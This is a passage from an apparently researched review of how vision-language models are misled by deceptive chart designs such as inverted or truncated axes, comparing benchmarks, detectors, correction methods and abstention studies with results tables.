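The ten models in the results are all from 2024 or 2025. The four closed models are OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The six open models are Gemma 3 12B, Pixtral 12B and four sizes of Qwen3-VL. The table shows Deception Scores for five of the ten models and the average for all ten, which is calculated from the published figures.

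| Design | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 2.09 | 1.85 |
| Unsuitable chart type | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Size scaled by radius | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Misleading colours | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
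| Aspect ratio | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Dual axis | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3D projection | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| **All designs** | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Inverted axes produced more than half of all the added error, partly because getting a trend's direction wrong moves the answer so far. A moderate increase is option 6 and a moderate decrease is option 2, so mistaking one for the other gives an error of 4. If every trend were moderate and the models read the faithful charts correctly, GPT-4o's average added error of 1.97 would mean that it got the direction wrong on about half of the inverted charts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.18 would mean that it did so on about one in twenty.

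The two Gemini models were much harder to mislead than the other eight, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was still sometimes misled. Its highest score was for misleading colours, the category where it is least certain that the charts are misleading, because 38 of the 100 pairs use shades that are hard to tell apart. If the model gets one of those maps wrong, it may have been unable to read the values. It should then have abstained, but none of the seven options allows that.

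Larger models weren't reliably harder to mislead. Among the four Qwen3-VL models, the score for unsuitable chart types rose with size, from −0.17 for the 2B model to 0.34, 1.58 and then 1.80 for the 32B model. The larger models may be better at describing the shape of a line, which raises their score when the line joins categories that have no natural order.

A low score doesn't necessarily show that a model is robust, because a model that hardly reads the chart, such as one that always picks the same option, can also score low. Qwen3-VL-2B scored exactly zero on truncated and dual axes, and the paper gives no significance test for either, presumably because none of the model's answers changed.

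Mahbub and colleagues also tested whether each design shifted the models' ratings by more than chance would explain. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which detects shifts in one consistent direction. Inverted axes had a significant effect on eight of the ten models, all except the two Gemini models. But the test can miss the effect of an inverted axis, which makes rising lines look like falling ones and vice versa, so the shifts in the ratings partly cancel if the set has both.

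The test and the score also give conflicting results in other cases. For GPT-4o, changing the aspect ratio had a significant effect (p = 0.03) but added almost no error (0.02). Unsuitable chart types added 0.50, but the shift was not significant (p = 0.47). The score is a better measure of how much harm a design does, while the test is mainly useful for ruling out noise when the shifts are all in the same direction.

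### Whether a rating has a right answer

The Deception Score assumes that each question has one correct option. The truncated-axis question, which asks the model to rate the difference in values between two bars, may not. In the football example, VisDeception's script converts the 15% gap to option 3. But a 15% gap is modest for two clubs' revenues and would be enormous for two sprinters' times, so without a stated scale, a model that picks option 4 hasn't made a mistake.

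For trends, the answer options do state a scale. A slight change covers less than 25% of the vertical axis range, a moderate one covers from 25% to less than 75%, and a strong one covers 75% or more. This gives the question a right answer, but that answer depends on how the designer drew the axis.

In the two-bar chart, the difference of 5 between A and B covers 8% of an axis from 0 to 60, which would be slight, but 25% of an axis from 40 to 60, which would be moderate. Both ratings would be correct for their own chart, although the data are the same. Rating a difference by its share of the axis range works for inverted axes, because inverting an axis doesn't change its range. For truncated axes, the rating has to be based on the values themselves, as the 15% in the football example seems to be.

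In a separate experiment, Tonglet and colleagues avoided the problem by not setting a right answer. They showed their 19 models four pairs of charts from Lauer and O'Brien's research and asked for ratings from 1 to 6. They counted a model as misled if it rated the two charts in a pair differently. Truncated axes shifted the ratings significantly on both a bar chart and a line chart, but badly scaled bubbles and a 3D pie did not. The average shift was about as large as in people. They acknowledge that four pairs are too few to say much about the designs in general.

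Comparing two replies from the same model also removes much of the difficulty in VisDeception. If a model rates a 15% gap as a 4 both times, any error in that rating cancels out and the pair contributes nothing to the result.

They don't always cancel, though. If the correct option is 3 and a model moves from 2 on the faithful chart to 4 on the truncated one, its score is also zero, even though the design moved its answer by two steps. If it moves from 2 to 3, it scores −1, as if the misleading chart had helped. A model that tends to underrate differences will therefore look more resistant to exaggeration than it is. Something like this may have happened to Gemma 3 12B, whose Deception Score for truncated axes was −0.09 even though they shifted its ratings significantly (p = 0.03).

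The clearest test is to ask for a number or a fact, such as what percentage larger B is than A. The correct answer is the same however the axis is drawn, so the size of the error shows how much the design misled the model. Ratings are closer to how people talk about charts and capture an overall impression that a number can miss, so a benchmark could ask for both.

### The earlier version of the test

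VisDeception grew out of a shorter study by the same team, *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025). The earlier study also used 800 pairs of charts, eight designs and ten models, but it counted unsuitable lines and unsuitable bars as separate designs and left out colours. It did not define correct answers, and it counted a model as misled if its rating changed between the two versions of a chart, even if the rating went from wrong to right.

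Inverted axes significantly affected all ten models, a changed aspect ratio nine, and truncated axes seven. 3D projection and lines that join unrelated categories each affected only three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again among the hardest to mislead. It pointed out the inverted axis in 79 of 100 cases, while the open models never did.

Nine of the ten models in the first study responded significantly to aspect ratio, but only one did in VisDeception. Most of the models were different, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies. It responded significantly to aspect ratio and truncated axes in the first study, but to neither in VisDeception.

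The wording of the options may partly explain why stretching a chart had only a small effect on models' answers. Stretching changes how steep a line looks but not how much of the vertical axis it covers. If VisDeception's aspect-ratio questions used the same options as its questions about inverted axes, a model that followed the options' definitions had no reason to change its answer. The small effect would then be evidence that models can apply an explicit rule, but it would be little help in predicting how they'd answer a user who just asks whether inflation rose sharply. Aspect ratio reportedly misled people more than any other design in Pandey and colleagues' study, so it's too early to treat it as harmless to models.

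Mahbub and colleagues also excluded misleading captions and annotations from VisDeception so that they could attribute each change in a model's answer to the chart's design. In real misinformation, the text and the design often suggest the same false conclusion, and the scores don't measure how models respond to the two together.

### Newer models

More recently, in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on ordinary charts rather than misleading ones. They used 53 questions modelled on a standard test for people, and asked each one 120 times with the options in different orders. Gemini answered 93.7% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude 79.9%, and all three beat the human average on most of the questions.

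These models have therefore overcome much, but not all, of the basic weakness that lowered the scores of the 2023 and 2024 models. Claude, for example, read single values off a line chart correctly every time but gave the right range only 22% of the time.

Seto and colleagues then asked the models to list the misleading elements in charts from another benchmark, Misleading ChartQA, and all three did poorly. This suggests that being good at reading ordinary charts doesn't make a model good at spotting misleading ones, but the test doesn't measure how much a misleading design would change the models' answers. A model might read 50 and 55 off the tick labels and correctly reply "10%" without mentioning the axis. It might also report that the axis starts at 40 and still call the difference large.

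## Detecting and correcting for misleading chart design

Researchers have worked on both detecting misleading charts and correcting for them. Detection means recognising that a chart is misleading and naming what is wrong with it, which helps editors who check charts before publication and readers who already have doubts. Correction means answering a question correctly despite the misleading design. People need this when they ask how much larger one value is than another and haven't noticed where the axis starts.

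### Asking whether a chart is misleading

Lo and Qu (2024), in *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, showed four models charts and asked whether each one depicted its data truthfully or misleadingly. The first test had 15 misleading charts and 12 sound ones. All four models labeled every misleading chart correctly, but they also labeled nearly all the sound ones misleading. ChatGPT correctly labeled three of the 12 sound charts, Microsoft's Copilot and the small open model LLaVA-NeXT one each, and Google's Gemini none. ChatGPT also identified the actual fault in only seven of the misleading charts and gave wrong reasons for the rest.

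A second prompt offered a five-point scale whose midpoint meant the model had too little information to judge. Copilot chose the midpoint for 21 of the 27 charts and was right about the other six. Lo and Qu report this as a perfect F1 score, which excludes the 21 charts Copilot didn't judge.

The third prompt gave the models a checklist, which asked whether the chart has a title, uses 3D effects, has an axis that begins at zero, and so on. ChatGPT named the right fault in 14 of the 15 misleading charts, but it still correctly accepted only three of the 12 sound ones. Copilot accepted seven sound charts and missed two misleading ones. These differences are rough because there were so few sound charts. Also, one of the five faults was a missing title, which makes a chart confusing rather than misleading.

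In *Can GPT-4 Models Detect Misleading Visualizations?*, Alexander, Nanda and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on charts that people had posted on the social media platform X. According to Tonglet and colleagues, the design part of this dataset has 1,460 charts, of which half are sound and the rest cover seven kinds of fault. Including so many sound charts makes it much better for measuring false alarms. But the test is hard to repeat, because other researchers have to pay X for access to the posts and the platform often removes them.

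### False alarms on sound charts

Tonglet and colleagues built Misviz, an open benchmark of 2,604 real charts, 31% of which are not misleading. More than half of the misleading charts come from a website that collects bad charts, and the others come from a Reddit forum for good ones. The model receives a prompt that defines 12 kinds of fault, and it must name up to three or reply that there are none.

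They also generated 57,665 charts from real data tables to train two smaller detectors. One is a rule checker, which extracts the axis labels and applies rules such as "a vertical axis that starts above zero is truncated". The other is a classifier that takes the image and the extracted labels as input. The table shows how these detectors and five VLMs did on Misviz. The rates for sound charts are calculated from the published accuracy and recall and the mix of charts in the test set.

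| Detector | Misleading charts flagged (%) | Sound charts flagged (%) | Faults named exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.3 | 39 | 53.6 |
| o3 | 90.1 | 31 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 86.5 | 60 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.9 | 77 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.5 | 39 | 5.2 |
| Trained classifier | 92.0 | 71 | 12.3 |
| Rule checker | 20.4 | 27 | 6.6 |

Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the classifier's yes-or-no detection of misleading charts generalizes from generated charts to real ones. This seems generous, because the classifier also flags most sound charts. Its accuracy was 72.8%, compared with about 69% for flagging every chart. The rule checker's warnings were correct 98.7% of the time on generated charts, but on real charts it flagged sound ones more often than misleading ones, because the program that extracts the labels was trained only on charts with much less varied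 axes.

GPT-4.1 and o3 are clearly better, but their false alarms would matter a great deal in practice. Misviz has more than twice as many misleading charts as sound ones, probably a higher share than in most places where people see charts. If one chart in ten were misleading, GPT-4.1 would, at the same error rates, give 94 correct warnings and about 350 false ones for every 1,000 charts.

Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 of GPT-4.1's errors on Misviz and found that 14 came from misapplying a definition. For example, the model labeled charts with several lines as dual-axis even if they had only one vertical axis. Another ten came from misjudging the size of bars or slices.

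Some of the rules are also too simple. One of the misleading charts in Misviz plots the global average temperature on an axis with such a wide range that the warming almost disappears. A designer who followed the rule against truncating axes by starting every temperature axis at zero could easily produce a chart like that.

### What a list of tricks gives away

The Misviz prompt makes detection easier than in ordinary use. It includes an instruction to look for misleading features, descriptions of all 12 kinds, and a note that usually only one applies, so the model only has to compare the chart with a list. Someone who asks whether enrolment went up provides no such list, so the model has to check the axis unprompted while answering a different question. He and Chen's explicit judgement gives a similar advantage on unanswerable questions, because the model is asked about the problem directly.

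A request to identify a chart's misleading features presupposes that the chart has some, which may also cause some of the false alarms. Mahbub and colleagues similarly object that the prompts or context in earlier detection studies often implied that the chart might be misleading. They make the same objection to *MisVisFix* (2025), an interactive dashboard by Das and Mueller that uses language models to find, explain and repair faults in charts.

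Correctly warning a model about a chart's fault does little to improve its answers. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet and colleagues told three small open models exactly which fault each misleading chart had, which no real detector could do without error. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points for two of the models and 4.9 points for the third, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

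### Taking the chart away

What worked better was to remove the misleading picture. Tonglet and colleagues tried this in two ways, both of which begin by having the VLM write out the chart's data as a table:

- **Answering from the table.** A language model that can't see images, Qwen2.5-7B, gets the table and the question, and answers without the chart.
- **Redrawing.** The same language model writes code that plots the table with the default settings of a standard plotting library. The VLM then answers from the new chart. If the code doesn't run, it gets the original chart instead.

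They tested both methods on 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about faithful ones.

| Model and charts | Original chart (% correct) | Table only (% correct) | Redrawn chart (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading charts** | | | |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.4 | 42.0 | 32.2 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 24.5 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23.8 | 44.1 | 25.9 |
| **Faithful charts** | | | |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.4 | 41.1 | 46.0 |
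| Ovis1.6-9B | 56.5 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 57.3 | 52.4 | 52.4 |

The three models scored 26 to 34 points lower on the misleading charts than on the faithful ones. Answering from the table recovered 15 to 20 of those points, and redrawing recovered 10, 15 and 2 points for the three models. The gap only roughly measures how much the misleading designs lowered scores, because many of the questions about the faithful charts differ from those about the misleading ones.

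Both methods also made the models worse at reading faithful charts. Using the table lowered their scores by 5 to 9 points, mainly because the VLM had copied values wrongly or left some out. Redrawing the chart lowered them by 2 to 5 points, which was not a significant drop.

Adding the table while keeping the original chart gave no significant gain, because the models tended to rely on the chart even when the table was correct.

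### When the extraction is misled too

Extracting a table helps only if the model reads the chart correctly, which it usually does for some designs. InternVL2.5-8B produced accurate tables for 17 of 21 charts with truncated axes, since it only had to line up the tops of the bars with the tick labels. It also did so for 6 of 7 charts whose bars or slices were the wrong size for their values, often because the values were printed on them.

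Other designs also cause extraction errors. The same model got the table right for only 4 of 26 charts with inverted axes, 1 of 12 with 3D effects and none of 8 with dual axes. On a dual-axis chart, it read both lines off the left-hand scale, then switched to the right-hand one for the last year. The language model that answers the question can't detect such mistakes because it never sees the chart. Redrawing has the same weakness, and the result looks more trustworthy than it should because the new chart presents the wrong values in a normal design. In a sample of 30 redrawn charts per model, only 11 to 13 had both a suitable design and the right values.

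Some problems remain even when the data table is extracted perfectly. Dates that are out of order on the chart are usually out of order in the table too, and any inconvenient data the designer left out will also be missing from the table. Tonglet and colleagues also found cases where a bad table led to the right answer by accident. The correct option was that the chart didn't give enough information, and the model chose it because the extraction had lost some values.

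Having one model extract a chart's table and another answer from it can also lower accuracy when the first model is strong. GPT-5 mini on its own correctly answered 53.2% of the questions about misleading charts. When it extracted the tables and Qwen2.5-7B answered from them, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 on faithful ones, because Qwen2.5-7B is a much weaker reasoner. ChartGemma, a small model that extracts tables well but reasons poorly, gained 27.3 and 23.4 points respectively from the same arrangement. So part of the benefit can come from having a better model answer the question.

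The remedies are still necessary for stronger models, though. In the same study, GPT-5 correctly answered 89.5% of the questions about faithful charts but 55.9% of those about misleading ones.

### Pointing the model at the fault

Another approach keeps the chart and directs the model's attention to the misleading part. To test it, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, built Misleading ChartQA, a benchmark of 3,026 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote seed questions for 60 combinations of fault and chart type, GPT-4o produced variations, and 20 PhD students in data visualisation checked the results. One wrong option in each question is the answer that the chart's design suggests, so Chen and colleagues can count how often a model picks that option and how often it picks a different wrong one.

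Their pipeline has the model detect and locate the misleading element before it answers. The table shows the pipeline's effect on a sample of the questions.

| Model | Correct, before → after (%) | Misled, before → after (%) | Other errors, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.9 → 39.1 | 38.4 → 33.2 | 26.7 → 27.7 |
| o1 | 34.4 → 42.7 | 35.6 → 34.0 | 30.0 → 23.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.2 → 38.3 | 29.5 → 35.9 | 36.3 → 25.8 |
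| InternVL2.5-78B | 48.0 → 48.8 | 32.0 → 32.9 | 20.1 → 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 30.9 → 22.4 | 40.6 → 45.9 | 28.5 → 31.7 |

Most of the larger models answered more questions correctly with the pipeline. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved mainly because they chose the misleading option less often, while o1 improved mostly by making fewer mistakes of other kinds. Step-by-step reasoning without the pipeline had already raised o1's accuracy to 38.1%, about half of its total gain. Claude chose the misleading option more often than before, and improved only because its other mistakes fell by more. The pipeline seems to have made Claude read the charts more carefully without making it harder to mislead.

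DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny and the smallest InternVL model got worse, probably because they couldn't locate the fault. Even Qwen2.5-VL-72B is poor at this. When Tonglet and colleagues asked it to draw boxes around the faults in Misviz charts, its boxes had an average overlap score of 13.1%, where 100% would be a perfect match.

Misleading ChartQA doesn't pair its charts with faithful versions, so it can't show how much of a model's error comes from misleading design, or whether the pipeline makes the model treat sound charts as misleading.

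### Checking regions against extracted values

ChartCynics, a system that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, built around the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, combines close inspection with data extraction:

1. A detector finds the title, the legend and both axes, and cuts out an enlarged image of each.
2. A diagnostic agent compares the chart and these crops with a list of known tricks. It doesn't see the question, so it can't look for evidence to support an answer it already favours. It writes a diagnosis, such as that the axis starts at 15,000, and an instruction, such as to ignore the bar heights and read the tick labels.
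3. Separately, text-recognition software extracts every word and number from the chart.
4. A summariser weighs the diagnosis against the extracted values and answers the question.

Combining text recognition with the diagnosis makes sense because text recognition is unaffected by a slope but doesn't identify what a number refers to. For the two-bar chart, it would return the tick labels and the letters A and B without indicating that A is 50, and the diagnosis supplies the connection between labels and values.

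Printed values make the extraction reliable. The system assigns high trust to a number printed on a bar and low trust to the data if the chart has only tick labels. Without printed values, it must estimate the data from visual positions, and many misleading designs exploit this kind of estimation. Such charts are therefore much harder to protect against, even though a careful reader could recover the values from the axis.

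Zhang and colleagues first trained the summariser to imitate worked examples, then used group relative policy optimisation with an extra penalty for choosing the misleading option. Accuracy on misleading charts rose from 45.57% for the unmodified model to 74.43%. The first stage added 22.95 points and the second added about six.

ChartCynics has a built-in list of tricks, so the user doesn't have to suspect that a chart is misleading. It may still miss a trick that isn't on the list. It may also diagnose a trick that isn't there, and the visual part of the system must treat each diagnosis as true when it reasons about the question. Zhang and colleagues report that this did not make ChartCynics treat ordinary charts as misleading too often. On a benchmark that mixes misleading and ordinary charts, they found that it read the ordinary ones better than specialised chart models did. If that holds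 for other collections of charts, it is an advantage over answering from a table, which lowered accuracy on ordinary charts.

### An extractor and a solver

Mahbub and colleagues wanted a remedy that needs neither a list of tricks nor retraining. In their method, an extraction agent first writes a structured description of the chart, with its data values, the range and direction of each axis, and whether the chart is drawn in 3D. A solver agent then gets the question, this description and the original chart.

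The extraction prompt doesn't mention deception, but the format has an optional field called "visual_warnings", where the model can note anything unusual. This is a much weaker hint than a list of 12 faults, but it still prompts the model to look for problems.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's Deception Score, the average error that the misleading design adds, fell 76%, from 0.099 to 0.024. The error was small to begin with, so over 800 pairs of charts the reduction totals only 60 steps on the seven-option scale. This is equivalent to correcting 15 trends that the model had reversed by four options each. Other models started with larger errors and had more room to improve.

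| Model | Score without the remedy | Score with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |

Eight of the ten models improved, and the average error score fell by about a third. GPT-4o still did worst on inverted axes, where its error score fell only from 1.97 to 1.35. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the remedy halved the error from inverted axes but doubled the smaller error from truncated axes, from 0.15 to 0.30.

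To find out why Gemini 2.5 Flash got slightly worse, Mahbub and colleagues compared its replies with Gemini 2.5 Pro's on 50 misleading charts. Sometimes Flash's extraction agent correctly identified an inverted axis, but the solver still relied on the slope of the line. The same reliance on the image made Tonglet and colleagues' tables ineffective when the original chart was still in view. In other cases the extraction was wrong. Flash identified one chart's truncated axis but misread the value for Russia, and the solver then used the wrong number.

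A remedy can also lower the Deception Score by making a model worse at reading faithful charts. Suppose a model is off by 0.5 options on faithful charts and 1.0 on misleading ones. If poor extraction raises its error on faithful charts to 1.0, its score falls from 0.5 to zero, even though it reads misleading charts no better. VisDeception includes the faithful charts needed to rule this out, but the main results for the remedy give only the difference between the two errors. The improvement may well be genuine, especially for inverted axes, where the initial error was so large, but reporting the two errors separately would make it easier to trust.

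### When a remedy is worth applying

A correction method that lowers accuracy on faithful charts may do more harm than good if most charts are faithful. Answering from a table raised Ovis1.6-9B's accuracy by 15.4 points on misleading charts but lowered it by 8.9 on faithful ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 37% of charts were misleading. Redrawing the chart raised accuracy by 14.7 points on misleading charts and lowered it by 3.3 on faithful ones, which reduces that threshold to about 18%.

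Tonglet and colleagues suggest running a detector first and correcting only the charts it flags. On Misviz, GPT-4.1 flagged 94% of misleading charts and 39% of sound ones. At those rates, if correction helped and harmed flagged charts as much as unflagged ones, the share of misleading charts needed to break even would fall to about 19% for the table and below 10% for redrawing. A detector with many false alarms could therefore still be useful for deciding which charts to correct, even if its warnings would annoy a human reader. More accurate extraction would help at least as much, since misread values cause most of the damage to sound charts.

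## Why abstention does not solve chart deception

When a chart loses the evidence a question depends on, the right response changes from an answer to ABSTAIN. When only the design of the chart changes, the right response stays the same. Let f(I, q) again be the ideal response to question q about image I. Take a faithful chart I whose correct answer is y, a copy I₀ without the evidence that q needs, and a misleading version I′ of the same data. Then:

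- f(I, q) = y
- f(I₀, q) = ABSTAIN
- f(I′, q) = y

A two-bar chart has an axis that starts at zero, and the correct answer to "How much larger is B than A?" is 10%. Abstention benchmarks test whether a model's reply changes when the chart has no tick labels. Mahbub and colleagues built VisDeception on the opposite requirement, that a robust model should give the same reply when the axis starts at 40 instead of zero.

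Suppose a detector could determine perfectly whether a chart has enough information to answer a question. It would output "answer" for both I and I′, so it couldn't distinguish the misleading chart from its faithful version. A system that relied on it would leave the model's reply unchanged, and a model that compares the bar heights would still answer 50%. A perfect detector would therefore barely narrow the gap between GPT-5's accuracy on faithful charts and on misleading ones. It would help only with questions whose correct option is that the chart gives too little information.

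Solving chart deception wouldn't solve abstention either. A system that always recovered the true data would turn I′ into a table with A = 50 and B = 55. A model asked why B rose could still read that table correctly and then make up a reason.

### Four methods on the two-bar chart

The next table applies four methods to the four questions about the two-bar chart. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, not experimental results. They assume that each method performs its intended task well and that the underlying model tends to rely on the bar heights.

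| Question and right response | Premise check | Confidence threshold | Answerability probe | Table extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How much larger is B, on the axis from 40?** 10% | Finds A and B, so the model answers, perhaps with 50% | Lets 50% through if the model is confident; otherwise abstains, which is also wrong | Signals "answerable", so the model answers, perhaps with 50% | Reads 50 and 55 off the axis, which gives 10% |
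| **What is the value of C?** There is no bar C | Finds no C and corrects the premise | Probably abstains, with no explanation | Signals "unanswerable", with no explanation | Has no row for C, which the answering model must notice |
| **Why did B rise?** Abstain | Lets the question through if it checks only for objects | Lets a plausible reason through if the model is confident | Signals "unanswerable" | Has two values and no causes, so the model must still abstain |
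| **How much larger is B, with the tick labels erased?** Abstain | Finds A and B, so the model answers | Lets 50% through if the model assumes an axis from zero | Signals "unanswerable" | Leaves the values blank at best, and invents them at worst |

Only table extraction answers the first question correctly. That entry has some experimental support, since InternVL2.5-8B extracted accurate tables from most charts with truncated axes. It would be much less certain for an inverted axis, where the same model usually failed. The probe's column is also generous, because real probes and trained detectors have often done badly on kinds of gap they weren't trained on, and even an ideal probe would let the 50% through.

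The confidence column depends on whether misled models are confident. The Deception Score can't measure this because it compares only the options a model picks. Misled models may well be confident, since ten sampled answers could all be 50%, just as they could with the tick labels erased. But a model that processes both the tall bar and the tick labels might answer 50% in some samples and 10% in others. A confidence threshold could then withhold the wrong answer, though the user would still not get the right one. When confidence is low, rereading the axis would be more useful than declining to answer.

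Training a model to abstain could even make it worse at reading misleading charts, though this too is a prediction. Madhusudhan and colleagues count contradictory evidence as a reason to abstain, and it was the case that Claude declined least often in documents. When a chart's axis starts at 40, its bars and tick labels seem to contradict each other, but they agree once the reader measures the bars from 40. A model that learned to decline whenever a picture and its numbers seem to conflict might decline many charts it could have read correctly.

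### Hidden objects and misleading views

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (May 2026) measured abstention on both missing and misleading evidence, but in pictures of rooms instead of charts. The researchers furnished 240 simulated rooms with software, so they knew the true size and position of every object. In some pictures, they put a piece of furniture between the camera and the object in question. If less than 5% of the object remained visible, a model could still tell whether it was visible, but not its position or size.

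In other pictures, they kept two similar objects, such as two chairs, in view but moved the camera closer to one so that it looked larger than it should. These conflicting views resemble a chart with a truncated axis, because nothing is missing but the picture still suggests a wrong comparison.

Eight models answered multiple-choice questions with "Cannot determine" among the options. The table gives precision and recall for six of them. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were on cases with hidden objects or conflicting views, and recall is the share of those cases on which it abstained. A model that abstained at random would have a precision of about 22% for hidden objects and 47% for conflicting views.

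| Model | Hidden objects, precision (%) | Hidden objects, recall (%) | Conflicting views, precision (%) | Conflicting views, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 64 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53 | 21 | 48 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 49 | 68 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 51 | 74 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45 | 42 | 33 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 54 | 8 | 83 | 1 |

No model exceeded 55% on both precision and recall for either kind of picture. But the models did respond to hidden objects, with about two to three times the precision of random abstention. On conflicting views, four of the eight models did no better, or barely better, than random, and the other four abstained in fewer than 9% of cases.

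Low recall on conflicting views isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers point out that a model need not decline all such views, and they don't treat declining as the correct reply. Someone who allows for distance can sometimes judge which chair is really larger, just as someone who reads the tick labels can compare the bars. A model should be judged on whether its answers are right, and most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's were wrong. On a sample of 300 questions about conflicting views, 33.7% of its replies matched the true sizes, 53.4% matched the sizes in the picture, and 6.7% were abstentions.

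When the researchers removed the pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 79.3% of the same questions. So the misleading picture mostly replaced abstentions with answers, many of them wrong. This is the best evidence here that misled models may be confident, though it is indirect because a model can choose an answer over "Cannot determine" and still be unsure of it. For hidden objects, the picture helped slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 49.3% of the unanswerable questions without it and 56.0% with it.

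The same thing happens with real photographs. The researchers collected 35 pairs of photographs, each showing the same two objects from two positions, with a different object nearer each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself on 23 pairs, each time favouring whichever object looked larger. At least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong, so the test doesn't require measuring the objects.

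Fine-tuning stopped Qwen2.5-VL-7B from being misled by conflicting views, but mostly by making it abstain. Replies that followed the picture fell from 58.6% to zero. Replies that matched the true sizes rose only from 3.4% to 13.8%, while abstentions rose from 37.9% to 86.2%. The test was probably small, since all these percentages are multiples of 1/29. If training had the same effect with charts, a model that had wrongly answered "50%" would instead say "I can't tell", even though the tick labels support an answer of 10%.

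Abstention learned on one kind of picture didn't carry over to the other, either. In an earlier version of the study, which counted declining a conflicting view as correct, the researchers trained one copy of the model only on conflicting views. It declined 86.8% of them, up from 42.9%, but its abstention on hidden objects fell from 41.0% to 7.7%. Training only on hidden objects slightly lowered abstention on both. Training on both raised abstention to 62.8% for hidden objects and 76.9% for conflicting views. If abstention transfers so poorly, learning to abstain seems unlikely to teach a model to read a truncated axis.

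### How the scores conflict

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about misleading charts correctly and is misled on the other 40. If it learns to decline those 40, an abstention benchmark counts the refusals as false negatives, because all 100 questions are answerable. Its accuracy stays at 60%, and it looks overcautious. Effective reliability, which subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer, rises from 0.2 to 0.6 if the penalty equals the credit for a right answer. This better reflects the benefit to the user, who still has no answer to 40 questions that could be answered from the charts.

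The Deception Score cannot record a refusal to answer, because it is calculated by subtracting option numbers and none of the seven options is a refusal. The middle option for trends, "No Clear Trend", means that the value hardly changed, which is a claim about the data.

Adding a refusal option wouldn't be enough, because researchers would also have to decide how to score it. Leaving out declined pairs would reward a model for declining the charts that mislead it most. If four pairs add errors of 0, 0, 2 and 4, the Deception Score is 1.5, but it falls to 0.67 if the model declines the misleading chart in the last pair. Scoring a refusal as option 4 would also distort the results. In one example from Mahbub and colleagues, the right answer is option 6, a moderate increase, but an inverted axis leads Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose option 2, a moderate decrease. A refusal would halve that error from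 4 to 2. When the right answer is option 4, a refusal would count as correct.

A fairer test could ask each question about all three charts, I, I₀ and I′, and give credit only if the model answers the first and third correctly and declines the second. A model that answers everything would fail on the chart without tick labels, and one that declines every odd-looking chart would fail on the chart whose axis starts at 40. A model that relies on the bar heights would fail on both.

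### Unanswerable questions about ordinary charts

People also ask questions that a chart can't answer, whether or not its design is misleading. CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers, includes some unanswerable questions. *CHARTQAPRO* (Masry, Islam and colleagues, 2025) also includes some in its benchmark of 1,341 charts from 157 websites and other online sources. Its unanswerable questions stay close to each chart's topic so that a model can't reject them as irrelevant.

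In Masry and colleagues' results, models that were better at reading charts were not consistently better at declining unanswerable questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the answerable questions, at 57.6%, but only 48.0% on the unanswerable ones. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, scored 31.4% on the answerable questions and 53.9% on the unanswerable ones. ChartGemma, whose extracted tables had helped another model resist misleading designs, got 0.3% of the unanswerable questions right.

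Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CHARTHAL*, distinguish three ways a question can fail to fit its chart. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write questions and answers about charts from CharXiv, then had experts check and refine them. Of the 1,062 questions, 239 fit the chart, 269 are irrelevant to it, 344 ask for information it doesn't contain, and 210 contradict it. GPT-4o judged the free-form replies and gave credit to those without invented or false content. The table shows five of the 15 models.

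| Model | Question fits the chart (%) | Information is missing (%) | Question contradicts the chart (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 31 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 53 | 50 |
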